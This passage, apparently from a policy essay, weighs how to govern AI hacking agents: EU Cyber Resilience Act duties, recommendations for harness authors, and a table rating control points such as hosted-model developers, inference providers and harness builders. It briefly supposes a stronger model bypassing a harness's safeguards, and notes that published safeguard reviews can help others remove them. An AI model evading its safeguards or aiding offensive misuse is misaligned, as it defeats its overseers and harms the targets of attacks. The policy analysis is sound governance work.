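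Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act looks closer to what Riegler and colleagues want. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over components from other suppliers, including free and open-source software, so that those components don't compromise the security of the finished product. Most of the Act's duties begin in December 2027. But the article protects a product's users from flaws in that product. The builder of a hacking harness with no flaws would meet this duty even if the harness were very good at exploiting flaws in other people's products. The article is a good precedent for making the person who assembles a product responsible for its parts, but it doesn't require anyone to measure offensive capability.

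Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and, if necessary, restrict their availability. The EU has no equivalent power over people who publish harnesses for these models. Creating one would take new legislation, but public bodies could start by setting requirements for the systems they buy. Riegler and colleagues suggest that buyers ask how much of a system's performance comes from the model, and that auditors be able to inspect the code behind the seller's answer.

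### What tool authors can do

Harm is harder to foresee when a user can replace the model. Happe and colleagues imagine an author who gives a hacking agent the best safeguards available. A user later connects a stronger model, which bypasses them in a way nobody could have predicted. They think this weakens the case for blaming the author. That is fair for the particular failure, but authors in 2026 know that stronger models appear every few months and that users swap them in, as Provos did. Whoever makes the swap should repeat the assessment, according to Riegler and colleagues' own principle.

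Happe and colleagues recommend that tool authors:

- keep logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did
- name the exact models they tested, and test at least two, to separate the harness's contribution from the model's
- publish a safety review of what the harness will refuse, what it can't reliably refuse, and how someone might modify it for misuse

Riegler and colleagues' study would not meet the second recommendation, because their pipeline ran on a single small model. The safety review is the most demanding of the three recommendations. It also carries some risk, because a detailed account of the safeguards can help someone remove them. Happe and colleagues want academic publishers to require such reviews. Such a requirement could influence researchers, whose prototypes others often build on, but not an anonymous developer who posts code online.

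They also favour keeping a person involved in an agent's decisions, but say this protects against accidents, not malice, since an attacker can approve each step. Authors also cannot rely on the usual practice of warning a software maker before releasing an exploit, because when an agent can attack many kinds of software, there is no single maker to warn.

### Comparing the control points

The table rates each control point on four criteria. Visibility is how much of an attack the controlling party can see. Reversibility is how easily that party can take back access or lift a control that proves mistaken. Burden is how much defenders lose, and substitution is how easily attackers can manage without whatever the party controls. High ratings are good for visibility and reversibility but bad for burden and substitution. The ratings are judgements and would change with a new generation of models.

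Inference providers and the servers that control attacks deserve more attention than they have received. Attackers can replace both, but defenders need relatively few resources to act against them, and mistakes are easy to correct. The table omits faster patching because it works regardless of which model, tool or host the attacker chose.

| Control point | Visibility | Reversibility | Burden on defenders | Ease of substitution |
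|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | **High.** It can monitor most requests. | **High.** It can close an account or relax a rule within hours. | **High.** Safeguards block legitimate work, and many defenders lack vetted access. | **Medium.** Open models are close at finding flaws but weaker at building exploits. |
| Decision to publish weights | **Low.** Nobody can monitor private copies. | **Low.** A developer can publish later but can't recall a release. | **Medium.** Defenders lose a model they could run privately, though a hosted version may remain. | **Medium.** A rival may take months to publish an equally good model. |
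| Inference provider | **High.** It processes every request. | **High.** It can ban or readmit a customer at any time. | **Medium.** Its filters would block some legitimate work, but defenders could run the model themselves. | **High.** An attacker can use a foreign provider or rent a server. |
| Cloud company renting processors | **Low.** It sees who pays and how much they use, but not why. | **High.** It can suspend a server and restore it. | **Low.** Most organisations can prove their identity easily. | **High.** Stolen accounts and foreign hosts avoid the check. |
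| Chips | **Low.** They can record the amount of computing but not its purpose. | **Medium.** Authorities could update the rules but not redesign chips already sold. | **Medium.** Faults or expired licences could interrupt legitimate work. | **High.** Published models run on older chips. |
| Code and model repositories | **Low.** They see uploads and downloads, but not later use. | **Low.** Removing a file leaves existing copies in circulation. | **High.** Defenders need the same code to test their systems. | **High.** Another site can host the same file. |
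| Harness builder | **Low.** An open-source author rarely knows who runs the code. | **Low.** Withdrawn harnesses keep circulating, as ARTEX did. | **Low.** An assessment duty takes testing time but leaves the harness available. | **High.** Attackers can use a harness whose author ignores the duty. |
| Servers that control attacks | **Medium.** Investigators see only the ones they find. | **High.** A host can restore a server it shut down by mistake. | **Low.** Defenders keep their tools. | **High.** An attacker can rent another server, though it takes time. |
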